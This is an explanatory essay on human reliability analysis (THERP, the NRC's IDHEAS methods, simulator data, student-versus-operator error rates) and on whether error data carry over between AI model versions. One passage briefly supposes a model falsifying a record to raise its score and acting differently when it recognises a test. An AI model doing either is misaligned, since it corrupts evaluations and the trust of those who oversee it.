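# Why human error data carries over between people, and whether AI error data carries over between model versions

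## What human reliability analysis and AI model versions are

Human reliability analysis is the engineering practice of estimating how likely people are to fail at tasks that a system's safety depends on. It developed around nuclear weapons and nuclear power plants, where one wrongly set valve can disable equipment that would otherwise stop an accident. Many of its numbers are decades old, and some come from people who never worked at a reactor, such as sailors reading meters in the 1950s. Analysts still use such numbers to predict the errors of future plant operators.

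Developers of AI language models also want to know how often their systems will fail at a task, and they can run thousands of tests in an afternoon. Yet a developer may doubt that last year's results describe this year's model, even when both models come from the same company and share most of their training data. Human reliability analysts, by contrast, trust old data about different people. Whether this difference is justified depends on why one person's errors help predict another's, and on whether AI models resemble one another in a comparable way.

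### How analysts count human error

The basic quantity in human reliability analysis is the human error probability, which is the number of times people fail at a given kind of task in a given context, divided by the number of times they attempt it. An error is any action outside the limits the system can tolerate, and calling it an error does not imply that the person is to blame.

One of the standard human error figures draws on a 1958 study in which British naval chief petty officers read power meters aloud. At 30 inches, roughly the distance at which a plant operator reads a panel, they made 60 errors in 2,520 readings, an error probability of 0.024. The study counted any reading more than one digit out as wrong, which is stricter than a control room usually needs, so Swain and Guttmann (1980) adjusted the figure in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power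 Plant Applications*. Other experiments had found that errors fell about tenfold when the tolerance widened by one digit, which brought 0.024 down to 0.0024. Swain and Guttmann raised this to 0.003 to allow for operators who stand farther from the meter. The choice of tolerance alone changed the estimate tenfold, so an error probability means little without the conditions attached to it.

These numbers are used in probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks a possible accident into steps that each succeed or fail, and combines their probabilities. The probability for a pump or a relay usually comes from engineering knowledge, while the probability for an operator's action comes from human reliability analysis. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) gives typical error probabilities of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for skilled actions, within a full range from 1 in 100,000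 to certain failure.

A performance-influencing factor is a condition, such as time pressure or a poor display, that raises or lowers the probability of error. Swain and Guttmann call it a "performance shaping factor". Analysts start from a base probability and adjust it for the factors present. The number of factors varies by method, from one to fifty by Boring's count. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's current scheme has twenty, including unfamiliar scenarios, task complexity, noise, staffing, training, interruptions and mental fatigue. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, lists all twenty with the error data for each.

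### Where the method and its data came from

Boring traces human reliability analysis to weapons reliability work in the 1950s. In 1962 Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, presented the first formal method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. Swain's group spent the rest of the decade collecting performance data, mainly to support the reliable assembly of nuclear weapons. The work moved to power plants after a 1969 discussion with Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø laboratory. Swain and Guttmann then did the human error analysis for the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an official assessment of accident risks at American plants. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, they issued their handbook as a draft in 1980 and in final form in 1983.

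Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, describe THERP as still one of the most widely used methods. They note that its equations for dependence, meaning how much failure at one task raises the chance of failing the next, have not changed in more than four decades. Because the original values had no documented basis and the handbook itself recommended updating them, THERP's long use is weak evidence that the numbers are right.

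Most of the original data also came from outside reactors. Swain and Guttmann ranked their sources by relevance, from nuclear plants at the top to laboratory experiments on artificial tasks at the bottom, and found that the more relevant sources generally had less data. Plants had recorded hardly any usable error probabilities. Incident reports existed, but they left out errors that somebody caught in time and rarely showed how many chances for error there had been.

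Swain and Guttmann made their boldest use of borrowed data when they estimated how often operators would err early in a major accident, in which a reactor suddenly loses its cooling water through a large break. No such accident had happened, so they drew on two military studies. In one, 153 commanders of US Air Force bombers described what crews did in real in-flight emergencies, and 15% of the critical actions they reported either failed to help or made matters worse. In the other, experimenters convinced newly recruited soldiers that misdirected artillery was landing near them, and 8 of 24 (33%) panicked and fled. Plant operators had practised emergencies less than the aircrews but knew their work better than the recruits, so Swain and Guttmann chose an error probability between the two, 0.25, with bounds from 0.03 to 0.75.

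They acknowledged that the aircrew figure divides bad actions by reported actions, rather than errors by opportunities, and that crews who died could not report anything. But the most important step here, placing operators between two other groups of people, is a judgement about resemblance that no count supports.

According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Collection and classification of human reliability data* (1998), there is no detailed guidance for deciding when error data from one situation apply to another, so analysts still normally have to judge for themselves. The agency says borrowing data may be suitable when the situations look similar and the needed data do not exist, as with a plant that is still being designed. It also suggests that countries with few reactors might pool their data with other countries to get more reliable probabilities.

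A bomber commander and a reactor operator may make similar errors because they share a cognitive architecture, the lasting arrangement of perception, attention, memory and decision-making that people have in common. Whaley, Xing and colleagues (2016) reviewed the psychological literature with this sort of foundation in mind in *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis*. They sorted the work of plant staff into five functions: noticing, understanding, deciding, acting and working as a team. For each function, they identified the immediate causes of failure, the mental mechanisms behind them, and the conditions that trigger those mechanisms. If the mechanisms are general, an error count from a cockpit is evidence about errors in a control room. A rival explanation is training and procedures, which make people in the same job behave alike whatever their minds have in common.

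### What changes between model versions

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers first train the network to predict text from books, websites and computer code, adjusting the weights a little after each batch of predictions. They then shape how the model answers and acts through post-training, in which it learns from example answers, people's ratings of its replies, and problems whose solutions a program can check.

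A model version is one fixed set of trained weights, released under its own name or date. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and software usually picks among the words partly at random, so the same version can get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. One can therefore speak of a version's error rate on a task, much as one does for a person.

Between one release and the next, a developer can change any of the following:

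- The training data. Developers add newer text, filter out poor text, alter the share of code or of particular languages, and mix in text that earlier models wrote.
- The network's design, for example how it draws on earlier parts of a long document, or whether all of its weights or only a selection take part in producing each word.
- Its size, meaning the number of weights. A change here usually goes with a change in the amount of computation spent on training.
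- Post-training. Developers can redo this stage without repeating the first one, which is much of the reason why releases can follow each other closely.
- The instructions and tools around the model. Companies place standing instructions ahead of the user's words, and connect the model to search engines, file systems or programs that run code.

Unlike the others, the last item does not change the model's weights. Two services can run the same version and fail at different rates because only one gives the model a calculator, just as the same operator does better with a well-designed panel. An error count for an AI system therefore applies to a version in a particular setup, and someone reusing the count has to know both.

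A "new model" can differ from the previous one by a little or a lot. The smallest change is an update within a model family, which is a group of versions from one developer that share a starting model, training data or training method. In a typical update, the developer takes the network from the previous release and repeats or extends its post-training, so most of what the first stage of training produced stays in place. For a new generation, the developer trains another network from the beginning, often a larger one with a somewhat different design. The new network need not reuse any weights, but the training text, methods and engineers may overlap heavily with those of the previous generation, so it can still belong to the same family without sharing a starting model. A rival developer's model shares neither weights nor private data with the first developer's, though both companies will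 have trained on much of the same public text and read the same published research.

A model's name is a poor guide to whether it is a light update or a new network. Developers choose version numbers for their own reasons and often publish little about training, so outsiders may be unable to tell. Human reliability analysts rarely face this problem, because even when they know little about a future operator, they know the operator will have a human brain.

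### Exchangeability

Suppose a hospital pharmacy has hired twenty technicians over the years. Each filled 1,000 prescriptions in their first month, and together they filled 60 of the 20,000 incorrectly, an error rate of 0.003. When a twenty-first technician starts, the manager can reasonably expect about three mistakes in the first 1,000 prescriptions, as long as the manager knows nothing that sets the newcomer apart.

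This forecast assumes what statisticians call exchangeability, which means that before seeing the data, we have no reason to think one member of a group is more likely to fail than another. If 1 stands for a technician who makes a mistake on a test prescription and 0 for one who does not, the group is exchangeable when every reordering of a sequence of results has the same probability. For three technicians, the sequence 1, 0, 0 must be as probable as 0, 0, 1. The probabilities should not depend on which technician is which, or on which one is new.

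The technicians need not be equally good for the group to be exchangeable. One may have made nine mistakes and another none, as long as nobody could have said in advance which would be which. Wide differences between them make the forecast for the newcomer less certain, and statistical methods can estimate by how much. But the newcomer is not exchangeable with the others if something known in advance suggests a higher or lower error rate. For example, if the newcomer will be the first to work with a machine that checks every label, the old rate no longer applies without adjustment.

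An analyst can often adjust for a known difference. For work under ordinary stress, Swain and Guttmann doubled the error probability for novices, people with less than six months in the job, on tasks that call for decisions, but left it unchanged for step-by-step procedures. They could then treat novices as exchangeable with one another. An analyst could estimate such a factor from earlier comparisons of novices with experienced staff, but this assumes that the next comparison will be like the earlier ones, which is exchangeability between comparisons instead of between people. Swain and Guttmann based their factor of two on judgement and said they might change it as data became available. Any forecast for a new pharmacist, pump or language model from the records of old ones needs some assumption of this form.

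For AI models the assumption looks doubtful at first sight, because developers issue a new version to change something, usually to reduce errors. Analysts therefore know in advance that the versions differ. They might be able to adjust for this difference, as with the novices. But if the new version changes the kinds of error as well as their number, no single multiplier would correct the old figure.

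### Error rates and inclinations

An error rate under stated conditions measures how often a system fails at a task that it is, so to speak, trying to do. It does not measure what the system is inclined to do when it has a choice. Swain and Guttmann made this distinction for people. Their handbook covers people who intend to do the right thing and sometimes fail, and it excludes malevolent behaviour such as sabotage. Some deliberate actions still count as errors in their sense. For example, an operator commits an error by ignoring a badly written procedure in the belief that another way is better.

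A similar distinction applies to AI. How often a model miscopies a dose from a medical record is an error rate, which can be measured with repeated trials for one version in one setting. Whether the model would falsify the record to get a better score is a matter of inclination. The answer may depend on whether the model's output changes when the test is recognisable as a test, a complication that meter-reading trials do not have. The comparison here between people and model versions covers only error rates.

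## The case that people share a mind that makes error data transferable

A pilot repeating a controller's instructions over the radio and a reactor operator taking instructions over the plant telephone have different jobs and training, but both have to take in a string of items, make sense of them and remember them long enough to use them. If people do this with much the same mental equipment whatever their job, the number of items that overloads a pilot should be a fair guide to the number that overloads an operator.

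The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has built its current methods of human reliability analysis, called IDHEAS, on this assumption. The NRC's *General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (2021) contains a model of how people carry out tasks and fail at them. The IDHEAS-DATA database, described in a 2020 draft by Xing and colleagues, sorts error rates from many industries and laboratories according to that model. Analysts then use the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) to calculate the human error probability for a particular event at a plant.

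The NRC was short of usable data, although researchers have gathered error data in aviation, manufacturing and health care since the 1950s. Data on the performance of nuclear plant operators have become available only in the last two decades. Analysts didn't use most of the data from other fields because the formats differed and the tasks seemed unlike anything an operator does.

The argument for applying one group's error data to another is that every task, however specialised, consists of a few kinds of mental work, and that people do each kind with the same mechanisms, such as attention and short-term memory. Conditions such as noise or an interruption cause errors by interfering with those mechanisms. So an error rate for one kind of mental work under certain conditions should roughly hold wherever people do the same work under the same conditions. Xing and colleagues state that people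 accomplish any task through five functions, that each function depends on cognitive mechanisms, and that conditions affect those mechanisms. They don't state outright that the mechanisms are alike in pilots, students and reactor operators, but they need this premise to use one group's errors for another.

If the argument is right, analysts can estimate error probabilities for work that hardly anyone has done yet. The NRC designed IDHEAS-ECA partly for such cases, such as crews transporting and setting up portable backup equipment in an emergency.

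### Five functions and how they fail

The five functions come from the review of psychological research by Whaley and colleagues, which the NRC published as NUREG-2114. The agency calls them macrocognitive functions because they describe thinking in real jobs and teams rather than in single laboratory tasks. Each function breaks down into smaller steps.

| Function | What people do | Some of the steps |
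|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice cues or gather information | Choose what to attend to; perceive and classify it; check and record it |
| Understanding | Fit the information to a mental model of the situation | Select data; choose or build the model; combine the two |
| Decision-making | Choose strategies, make plans, weigh options | Set goals and criteria; decide; evaluate the plan |
| Action | Carry out the plan to change a component or system | Prepare; carry out the steps; check and adjust the result |
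| Coordination between teams | Work with other teams on the same action | Share information and resources; keep a common picture of events |

An individual or a team can perform any of the first four. Only coordination requires more than one team.

IDHEAS-ECA has five cognitive failure modes, one for the failure of each of these functions. The general methodology also divides the functions into 28 steps, each of which can fail, and at a still finer level it lists failures that an observer could see. An operator who misses an alarm has failed at detection, but a detailed record might show whether the operator was watching the wrong panel or saw the alarm and misread it. The finer levels are useful for collecting data because some studies record exactly what went wrong, while others record only that the task failed.

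### Twenty conditions

A failure mode covers what went wrong. The performance-influencing factors cover the circumstances, and IDHEAS has twenty of them in four groups:

- Environment and situation: access to the work location and whether people can stay there, visibility, noise, temperature and humidity, and resistance to physical movement.
- System: how clearly the plant and its instruments reveal their state, the design of displays and controls, and equipment and tools.
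- Personnel: staffing, procedures, training, team and organisational factors, and work processes.
- Task: the availability and reliability of information, familiarity of the scenario, interruptions and multitasking, complexity, mental fatigue, time pressure and stress, and physical demands.

Each factor has several attributes, which are specific ways conditions can be bad. Xing and colleagues preferred coding attributes to using broad labels because one research team may rate a task's complexity as high when another would rate it as low, while "eleven messages to remember" means the same thing to both.

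The personnel group covers the plant's staffing levels, training, instructions and organisation of work, rather than the traits of individual workers. None of the twenty factors is about intelligence, age or temperament. Even fatigue and stress, which affect some people more than others, appear in the task group, as effects of the work on whoever does it.

### From a cockpit to a control room

To demonstrate the transfer of data, Xing and colleagues use a study by Prinzo and colleagues of radio messages between air traffic controllers and pilots. Pilots read each message back so that the controller can catch mistakes. Prinzo and colleagues examined thousands of transmissions and counted an error when a pilot read back a key message incorrectly or left it out.

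The NRC staff first worked out what the pilots were doing and under what conditions. The pilots held the information in memory until the transmission ended. They worked alone, with nobody checking them and no time limit.

Next, the staff classed a readback error under the failure mode of understanding, because a pilot has to identify, comprehend and relate all the key messages in a transmission. They could arguably have chosen detection instead, since a pilot who mishears a number has failed before understanding begins. The choice determines which control-room errors the data apply to.

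The staff then matched the conditions to factors. The main one was task complexity, and the attribute was the number of key messages to be kept in mind. The absence of a second person to check was another, under work processes. They also noted that the recordings mixed normal and emergency operations, and that distraction, stress or fatigue might have raised some of the rates. The resulting entry in the database contains these error rates:

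| Key messages in one transmission | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6% |
| 8 | 5% |
| 11 | 11% |
| 15 | 23% |
| 17 | 32% |
| More than 20 | Over 50% |

The task description includes the word "pilot", but that doesn't affect how the entry is filed. Suppose an analyst wants the probability that a plant operator will misunderstand an eleven-item instruction given by telephone. If this were the only relevant entry, the analyst would start from about 0.11, and might lower it if a colleague at the plant listens in, because the pilots had no one doing that. In practice the NRC staff combine entries that share a failure mode and an attribute, separate the effects of mixed causes, and check whether the result is reasonable.

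The pilots' flying experience did not correlate with their error rates in the study. This favours the idea of a shared mind, because it is what one would expect if the errors come from a memory limit that practice does little to raise. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because everyone in the study was already a pilot, and people with no radio training might do far worse.

Not all error data is transferable. Xing and colleagues mention a study of British railway accidents in which safety culture made up 19% of the contributing factors, familiarity 15% and distraction 13%. These figures help show which conditions matter, but calculating an error probability also requires a count of the opportunities for error, which they don't include. Error rates averaged over unknown conditions are also of little use, except as a rough check on estimates made in other ways.

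The sorting depends on judgement. Chang (2024) reports in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* that an NRC working group applying IDHEAS-ECA to the agency's plant models had trouble telling when it could leave failures of understanding and decision-making out of an analysis. Some factors have ten levels of severity, and the analysts could not confidently pick one. Two analysts could therefore agree that pilots and operators have the same kind of mind and still borrow different numbers.

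### The formula

IDHEAS treats three of the twenty factors as basic: the information available, familiarity with the scenario, and the complexity of the task. Each contributes its own error probability, and together they give a base probability for a failure mode:

P_base = 1 − (1 − P_information)(1 − P_familiarity)(1 − P_complexity)

This is the probability that at least one of the three causes a failure, if they act independently. With 0.01 for each, the base is 0.0297, slightly less than their sum.

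When none of the three is a problem, analysts use the lowest error probability that people achieve in good conditions. One such figure comes from a German study of plant maintenance, in which workers selected the wrong control on a panel 7 times in 8,058 operations, or a little under once in 1,000.

The other seventeen factors enter as weights, each calculated as the error rate with the factor present divided by the error rate without it. For interruptions, the database includes an experiment by Altmann and colleagues in which trained participants followed a memorised sequence of steps on a computer. They lost their place 2% of the time without interruptions, 4% after a 3-second interruption, 10% after a 13-second one and 14% after a 22-second one, which gives weights of 2, 5 and 7. The interruptions disrupted participants' memory of their place but not their execution of each step. They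 performed the right step incorrectly 2% of the time however long the interruption was, so the weight for that kind of error is 1.

The probability of a failure mode, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ, is then:

P_mode = P_base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + … + (wₙ − 1)]

With a base probability of 0.001 and two factors weighted 3 and 2, the bracket is 1 + (3 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 4, so the error probability is 0.004. The full formula also has a multiplier for factors that interact and a divisor for the chance that someone corrects the failure in time. Both are 1 unless the analyst has reason to change them.

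Analysts calculate the probability of a cognitive failure, P_c, by combining the probabilities of the failure modes for all the critical tasks in an action, in the same way as the three base factors. A crew that makes no mistake can still be too slow, so analysts also estimate P_t, the probability that the action takes longer than the time available. The human error probability is 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t).

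The formula has no term for who performs the task. Differences between crews enter only through P_t, because some crews work faster than others. In one simulated loss of cooling water, four American crews shut down the reactor's coolant pumps between 7.6 and 11.5 minutes into the scenario. For cognitive errors, the same base and weights apply to everyone.

The NRC can accept this and still hold that some people are more error-prone than others. An analyst estimating the risk of a future accident usually doesn't know who will be on duty, so Xing and colleagues say that ideal data would come from a variety of personnel, to represent the average operator. One developer of an older British method made a similar point about conditions that improve performance. The developer's team tried for two years to include these conditions but found no consistent benefit. They called this the "John Wayne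 effect", because "maybe John Wayne would not be on shift that day".

To apply the formula to operators at one plant, an analyst only has to assume that the operators are exchangeable, as in the forecast for the new pharmacy technician. Using a weight from computer users or a base rate from pilots requires a stronger assumption, because the analyst knows that these people are not operators. The analyst has to assume that the failure mode and the factors capture every difference that affects the error rate. The case for a shared mind is a reason to think that they might.

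### Whether the arithmetic holds

The NRC commissioned Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to review the formula. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) compared it with six other methods and interviewed eight people who had developed or studied such methods. The NRC issued their report, *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, in its 2024 series of research letters.

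None of the other methods divides the factors into three that set a base and seventeen that adjust it. The developers agreed that some factors, such as an unfamiliar situation, tend to matter more than others, but saw no reason to handle them with different mathematics. Baweja and colleagues concluded that the division lacks support so far, but did not rule it out.

They also looked at whether effects should add or multiply. Most older methods multiply, so weights of 3 and 2 would raise a probability of 0.001 to 0.006 instead of 0.004. The developers mostly explained this as historical convention, and some liked multiplication because it gives higher, more cautious estimates. The few studies that test the question tend to favour addition, and the NRC adds its weights. Yet all but one of the developers believed that factors influence one another, and simply adding or multiplying the weights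 doesn't account for that.

Two data sets in the 2020 draft show how much this can matter. In one, a study of drivers by Patten and colleagues, experienced drivers made errors at a rate of 0.12 on simple tasks and 0.25 on complex ones, while inexperienced drivers had a rate of 0.21 on simple tasks. If the effects of complexity and inexperience add, inexperienced drivers should have a rate of 0.34 on complex tasks. If they multiply, the rate should be about 0.44. The actual rate was 0.32, which is closer to the sum. The NRC's formula would multiply the two effects, because it includes complexity in the base and treats experience as part of training, which is a weight. Its estimate would be more than a third too high.

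In the other experiment, pilots in a centrifuge read aircraft dials at different levels of light. In the brightest light they misread 7% of the dials, whether the acceleration was two or four times gravity. With one-thousandth of that light, they misread 20% at the lower acceleration and 45% at the higher. Adding or multiplying the two separate effects would predict only 20% at the higher acceleration, because acceleration made no difference in the brightest light. An analyst who knew of this experiment could set the interaction multiplier to 2.25, but at its usual value of 1 the formula would predict fewer than half of the errors.

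These misses are modest compared with the uncertainty that risk analysts are used to. Swain and Guttmann's bounds on the probability of operator error in a major accident ran from 0.03 to 0.75. The misses are also stronger evidence against the arithmetic than against a shared mind, because dim light and acceleration could compound in the same way in everybody. But someone who borrows a weight needs the arithmetic to be right as well as people to be alike.

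The formula can also produce probabilities above 1, which are impossible. For example, a base of 0.2 with weights of 4 and 3 gives 1.2. Baweja and colleagues took the three most severe weights for each failure mode and tried them with 3,671 sets of base values. The result exceeded 1 in about 2% of cases for coordination between teams, 20% for detection, 28% for action, 80% for decision-making and 86% for understanding. The highest value was almost 48. The detailed results in the review's appendix support these percentages, although its main text gives a lower range, from about 1% to nearly 50%. Because the scenarios were deliberately severe, the percentages do not show how often an ordinary analysis goes wrong.

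The trouble comes from applying a ratio measured at one base rate to a different base rate. Interruptions of 22 seconds made people seven times as likely to lose their place when they started from 2%. They could not have the same effect on people who already lost their place 20% of the time, because the result would be 140%. A weight from an easy laboratory task may therefore overstate the effect of the same condition on a hard task, even if the condition works on the same mechanism in both. Baweja and colleagues suggested passing the results through an S-shaped curve, which keeps them in the same order but below 1. The developer of another method that can exceed 1 was less worried, and took such a result as a sign of a serious problem in the scenario.

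### Whether the data hold

Xing and colleagues warned in their draft that nobody had independently verified the accuracy or appropriateness of its entries, and advised analysts to check them before use. The draft gives contradictory error rates for the pilot study. The database entry lists 11% for eleven messages and 23% for fifteen, but an earlier passage lists 30% for twelve.

The NRC published a newer account of the database, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), in January. *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025) followed in July with a check of the entries. Verification matters a great deal because people assembled the database by hand from hundreds of pages of other studies. But even a correctly copied error rate for pilots may be a poor guide to operators. Finding out requires comparing borrowed rates with operators' actual performance.

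The NRC collects such evidence in SACADA (the Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application), a database of operators' performance in simulator training. SACADA uses the same five functions as IDHEAS. For each thing a crew should do in a scenario, it records the context and the result.

In an example from Chang, fourteen crews faced a series of equipment failures, beginning with the loss of a cooling-water pump. One crew did not notice that the pump had stopped. The entry for this error lists the task as detecting information. It also records that the alarm panel was dark beforehand, that the crew had to notice the problem without a procedure prompting it to look, and that nothing foreseeable made this harder. The comments on the crew mention poor practices and a "lack of questioning attitude".

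One failure in fourteen trials is 7%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 34%. If the true rate were one in 1,000, it would take about 70 such sessions to expect a single failure. Separating the results by context leaves even fewer trials for each estimate. Twenty factors that are either present or absent allow 1,048,576 combinations for a single failure mode, more than any training programme could cover one task at a time, and many factors come in several degrees, which adds more combinations.

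SACADA therefore relies on the rule that people are about equally reliable at different tasks in the same context. Noticing a stopped pump and noticing a closed valve can count as trials of the same thing, as long as each depends on an alarm on a dark panel and no procedure prompts the crew. The rule extends the argument for a shared mind from people to tasks. If errors come from general mechanisms and the context describes everything that affects those mechanisms, it should not matter which equipment the alarm belongs to.

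The rule can also turn out to be wrong. If two tasks have the same recorded context but clearly different error rates, the recorded context must be missing something. The same applies to two sources of data, where the evidence is mixed. Xing and colleagues reported that results from controlled psychological experiments were consistent with those from simulations of complex nuclear scenarios, and cited this as support for using both. Four years later, Chang wrote that preliminary comparisons of simulator data with other sources, such as maintenance records, had found discrepancies in human reliability that "cannot be neglected", and their causes were still unknown. The NRC also sought new evidence when the equipment changed. To update the numbers in IDHEAS-ECA, it required error data from fully digital control rooms and asked Idaho National Laboratory to search earlier studies for it.

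A defender of shared minds can reply that pilots, maintenance workers and control-room operators work under conditions that differ in ways nobody has properly recorded yet. That may well be true, and adding the missing conditions would improve the method. But if analysts split a context every time two rates disagree, no data can ever disprove the rule, and each new context has fewer trials. The reply is convincing only when the added condition also predicts errors in data that analysts didn't use to identify it.

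Chang's simulator data point to one such condition. Crews failed to detect signals mostly because they had to notice them for themselves, whereas the actions in the NRC's standard risk models typically begin with a procedure that directs the crew to the signal. Chang concludes that the two situations could have significantly different error probabilities. The operator's eyesight and memory are the same in both, and the difference is the plant's written instruction.

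## The case that selection, training and procedures do much of the work

Nuclear plant operators resemble one another partly because their employers screen applicants with tests, train those who pass in the same courses, and have them follow the same procedures at the same panels. If this is the main reason one operator's errors help predict another's, error data should transfer well between crews at similar plants and poorly from pilots or students to operators. The mechanisms of memory and attention that all people share might explain only a small part of the regularity in error rates.

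### Differences that have causes

Human reliability analysts usually estimate errors for an average crew and treat variation between crews as random. In *Individual Differences in Human Reliability Analysis*, Joe and Boring (2014) argue instead that differences between operators have causes that researchers can find and measure. They therefore class these differences as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing enough, rather than aleatory uncertainty, which is chance that no further knowledge would remove.

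An average error rate borrowed from one plant can mislead at another if the mix of crews differs. Suppose half the crews at a plant fail a task 1% of the time and the other half fail it 9% of the time. The average, 5%, is a sound forecast for a crew picked at random, although no crew actually fails at that rate. If only a fifth of the crews at another plant have the 9% rate and the rest have the 1% rate, the average there is 2.6%, so the borrowed 5% is nearly double the true figure. Joe and Boring suspect that many error probabilities are averages over hidden mixtures like this.

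Their evidence comes from nuclear plants and from psychology. Toquam and colleagues, who studied crews in Japan, traced differences in performance to the task, the members' intelligence and personality, and the crew's cohesion and ways of communicating. Other researchers linked operators' performance to emotional stability, perceptual speed and memory. Outside the industry, psychologists found that people with greater cognitive ability committed fewer reasoning fallacies, and that people who like risk consistently chose riskier options when the odds were unclear.

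These findings support the claim that the differences have causes, but they don't show how much the differences affect error rates. Joe and Boring give no error probabilities for calm and anxious operators, for example, so such traits might change an error rate by 10% or by a factor of ten.

One of their examples concerns plant rules about using procedures. In a review by Heimdal, crews that followed procedures word for word were faster at simple tasks, while crews whose plants did not require this tended to be faster and more accurate at complex ones. An employer's rule about how to use a procedure can therefore change which tasks its crews do well. An analyst who applied data from one such plant to the other would overestimate crew performance on one type of task and underestimate it on the other.

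Joe and Boring also concede that reactor operators go through rigorous screening for mental capacity, and that extensive training reduces their individual differences. For well-understood situations, they see no reason to expect significant differences between crews with similar capabilities, background and training who use the same control room and identical procedures. They do expect differences when a situation is ambiguous or complex. A plant or a regulator arranges nearly everything they list as making crews alike.

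### How well analysts predict real crews

If borrowed data and general methods work, analysts should be able to predict how crews will do in an accident. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) draws lessons from a large test of this. Fourteen European crews faced simulated accidents at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. According to *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (2018), 13 teams of analysts predicted how the crews would perform. In one type of accident, a steam generator tube bursts and lets reactor water into the steam system. In the other, the plant loses feedwater, which carries heat away through the steam generators. The NRC counts nine human actions in the first type and four in the second.

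Crews with the same training, procedures and instruments still chose different actions. They also varied more in complex scenarios than in simple ones, as Joe and Boring would expect. But only one method was applied by more than one team, so for the others nobody could tell whether a poor prediction came from the method or from the analysts.

A follow-up in the United States put at least two teams on each of four methods, with a ninth team using a hybrid. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, describe how four crews from one American plant went through three scenarios on the plant's own training simulator. The researchers obtained results for four actions:

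| Scenario | Crews that failed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of cooling water and of seal water for the coolant pumps | 4 of 4 | Very difficult |
| Loss of feedwater, then a burst tube: one action | 3 of 4 | Difficult |
| Loss of feedwater, then a burst tube: another action | 0 of 4 | Fairly difficult to difficult |
| Burst tube with no complications | 0 of 3 | Easy |

For three of the four actions, every crew had the same result, so the situation evidently mattered more than which crew was on duty. This could be because people's minds work alike or because the crews had shared training. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, since all the crews came from one plant. The sample is also very small. Even if each crew had a 30% chance of failing, all four would succeed about a quarter of the time.

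The analysts mostly ranked the actions correctly by difficulty, although some confused the two hardest and many underestimated the hardest. For most actions, estimates from teams using the same method differed by a factor of ten or less. Estimates for the easiest action varied a good deal, apparently because analysts disagree about how often people fail in good conditions.

Liao and colleagues thought the teams had been somewhat more consistent than in the international study, and offered several possible reasons. Some analysts had learned from the earlier study, and this time they could visit the plant and interview its staff. The analysts may also have found American crews easier to predict than foreign ones because they knew how American crews work and use procedures. If so, some of the knowledge analysts need is specific to the crews' country. But Liao and colleagues could not separate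 the effects of these factors.

The choice of method can make a larger difference than the choice of analyst. *Understanding Methodological Differences in Human Reliability Analysis* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares Korea's standard method with the NRC's IDHEAS-ECA on the same 26 operator actions at a French-designed reactor. IDHEAS-ECA gave the lower error probability for 20 actions and the higher one for six, and the two methods differed by more than a factor of ten for 11. The widest gap was for switching a power supply to its alternate source, where the Korean method gave 4.7% and IDHEAS-ECA gave 0.04%. For shutting down the reactor through its trip switchgear, the Korean method gave 0.07% and IDHEAS-ECA gave 3.3%. The IDHEAS-ECA figure is higher because the analysts allowed for operators hesitating over a shutdown that would be very expensive if it proved unnecessary.

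Finding out which of two methods is closer to the truth requires tasks with known error rates, which Barry Kirwan and colleagues assembled in the 1990s. In *The validation of three Human Reliability Quantification techniques* (1997), they tested THERP and two British methods, HEART and JHEDI. Thirty practising analysts, ten for each method, estimated the probabilities of 30 errors for which the researchers had real figures. Overall, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the real figure, and 38% were within a factor of three. Bad estimates were more often too high than too low.

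Coming within a factor of ten is weak evidence that the analysts estimated well. Boring puts typical error probabilities for skilled actions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, so someone who answered 0.003 every time would be within a factor of ten for all of them. Better evidence is that the estimates of 23 of the 30 analysts correlated significantly with the real figures, which a constant guess could not do. The analysts could tell error-prone tasks from safe ones, but most of their numbers were off by more than a factor of three. This kind of test would not reveal a factor-of-two difference between operators and students.

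### Students at the controls

Idaho National Laboratory has compared students and licensed operators directly. Its Simplified Human Error Experimental Program (SHEEP) records students' errors on simple simulators, because licensed operators and full control-room simulators are scarce and expensive. In *A framework to collect human reliability analysis data for nuclear power plants*, Park, Boring and colleagues (2022) set out a plan to measure the gaps between students and operators, and between simple and full simulators, and use those gaps to infer how operators would perform in a real control room.

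The simpler of the two simulators, the Rancor Microworld, runs on a laptop. The Compact Nuclear Simulator, modelled on a Westinghouse reactor, has more complicated systems, displays and procedures. One person operates each simulator. The students were studying nuclear engineering at Chosun University in South Korea and had taken courses in reactor theory and control, so they already had relevant knowledge. For the first Rancor experiment, the students trained on the simulator for about three hours and the operators for about two.

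*Comparison of Error Rate Depending on Operator Expertise and Simulator Complexity* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2023) reported average error rates for 36 students and 36 operators. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) published the underlying counts, so readers can calculate a pooled rate by dividing total errors by total opportunities.

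| Simulator and calculation | Students | Operators | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rancor, average | 0.95% | 0.59% | 1.6 |
| Rancor, pooled | 0.94% | 0.65% | 1.5 |
| Compact Nuclear Simulator, average | 1.68% | 0.51% | 3.3 |
| Compact Nuclear Simulator, pooled | 0.95% | 0.30% | 3.2 |

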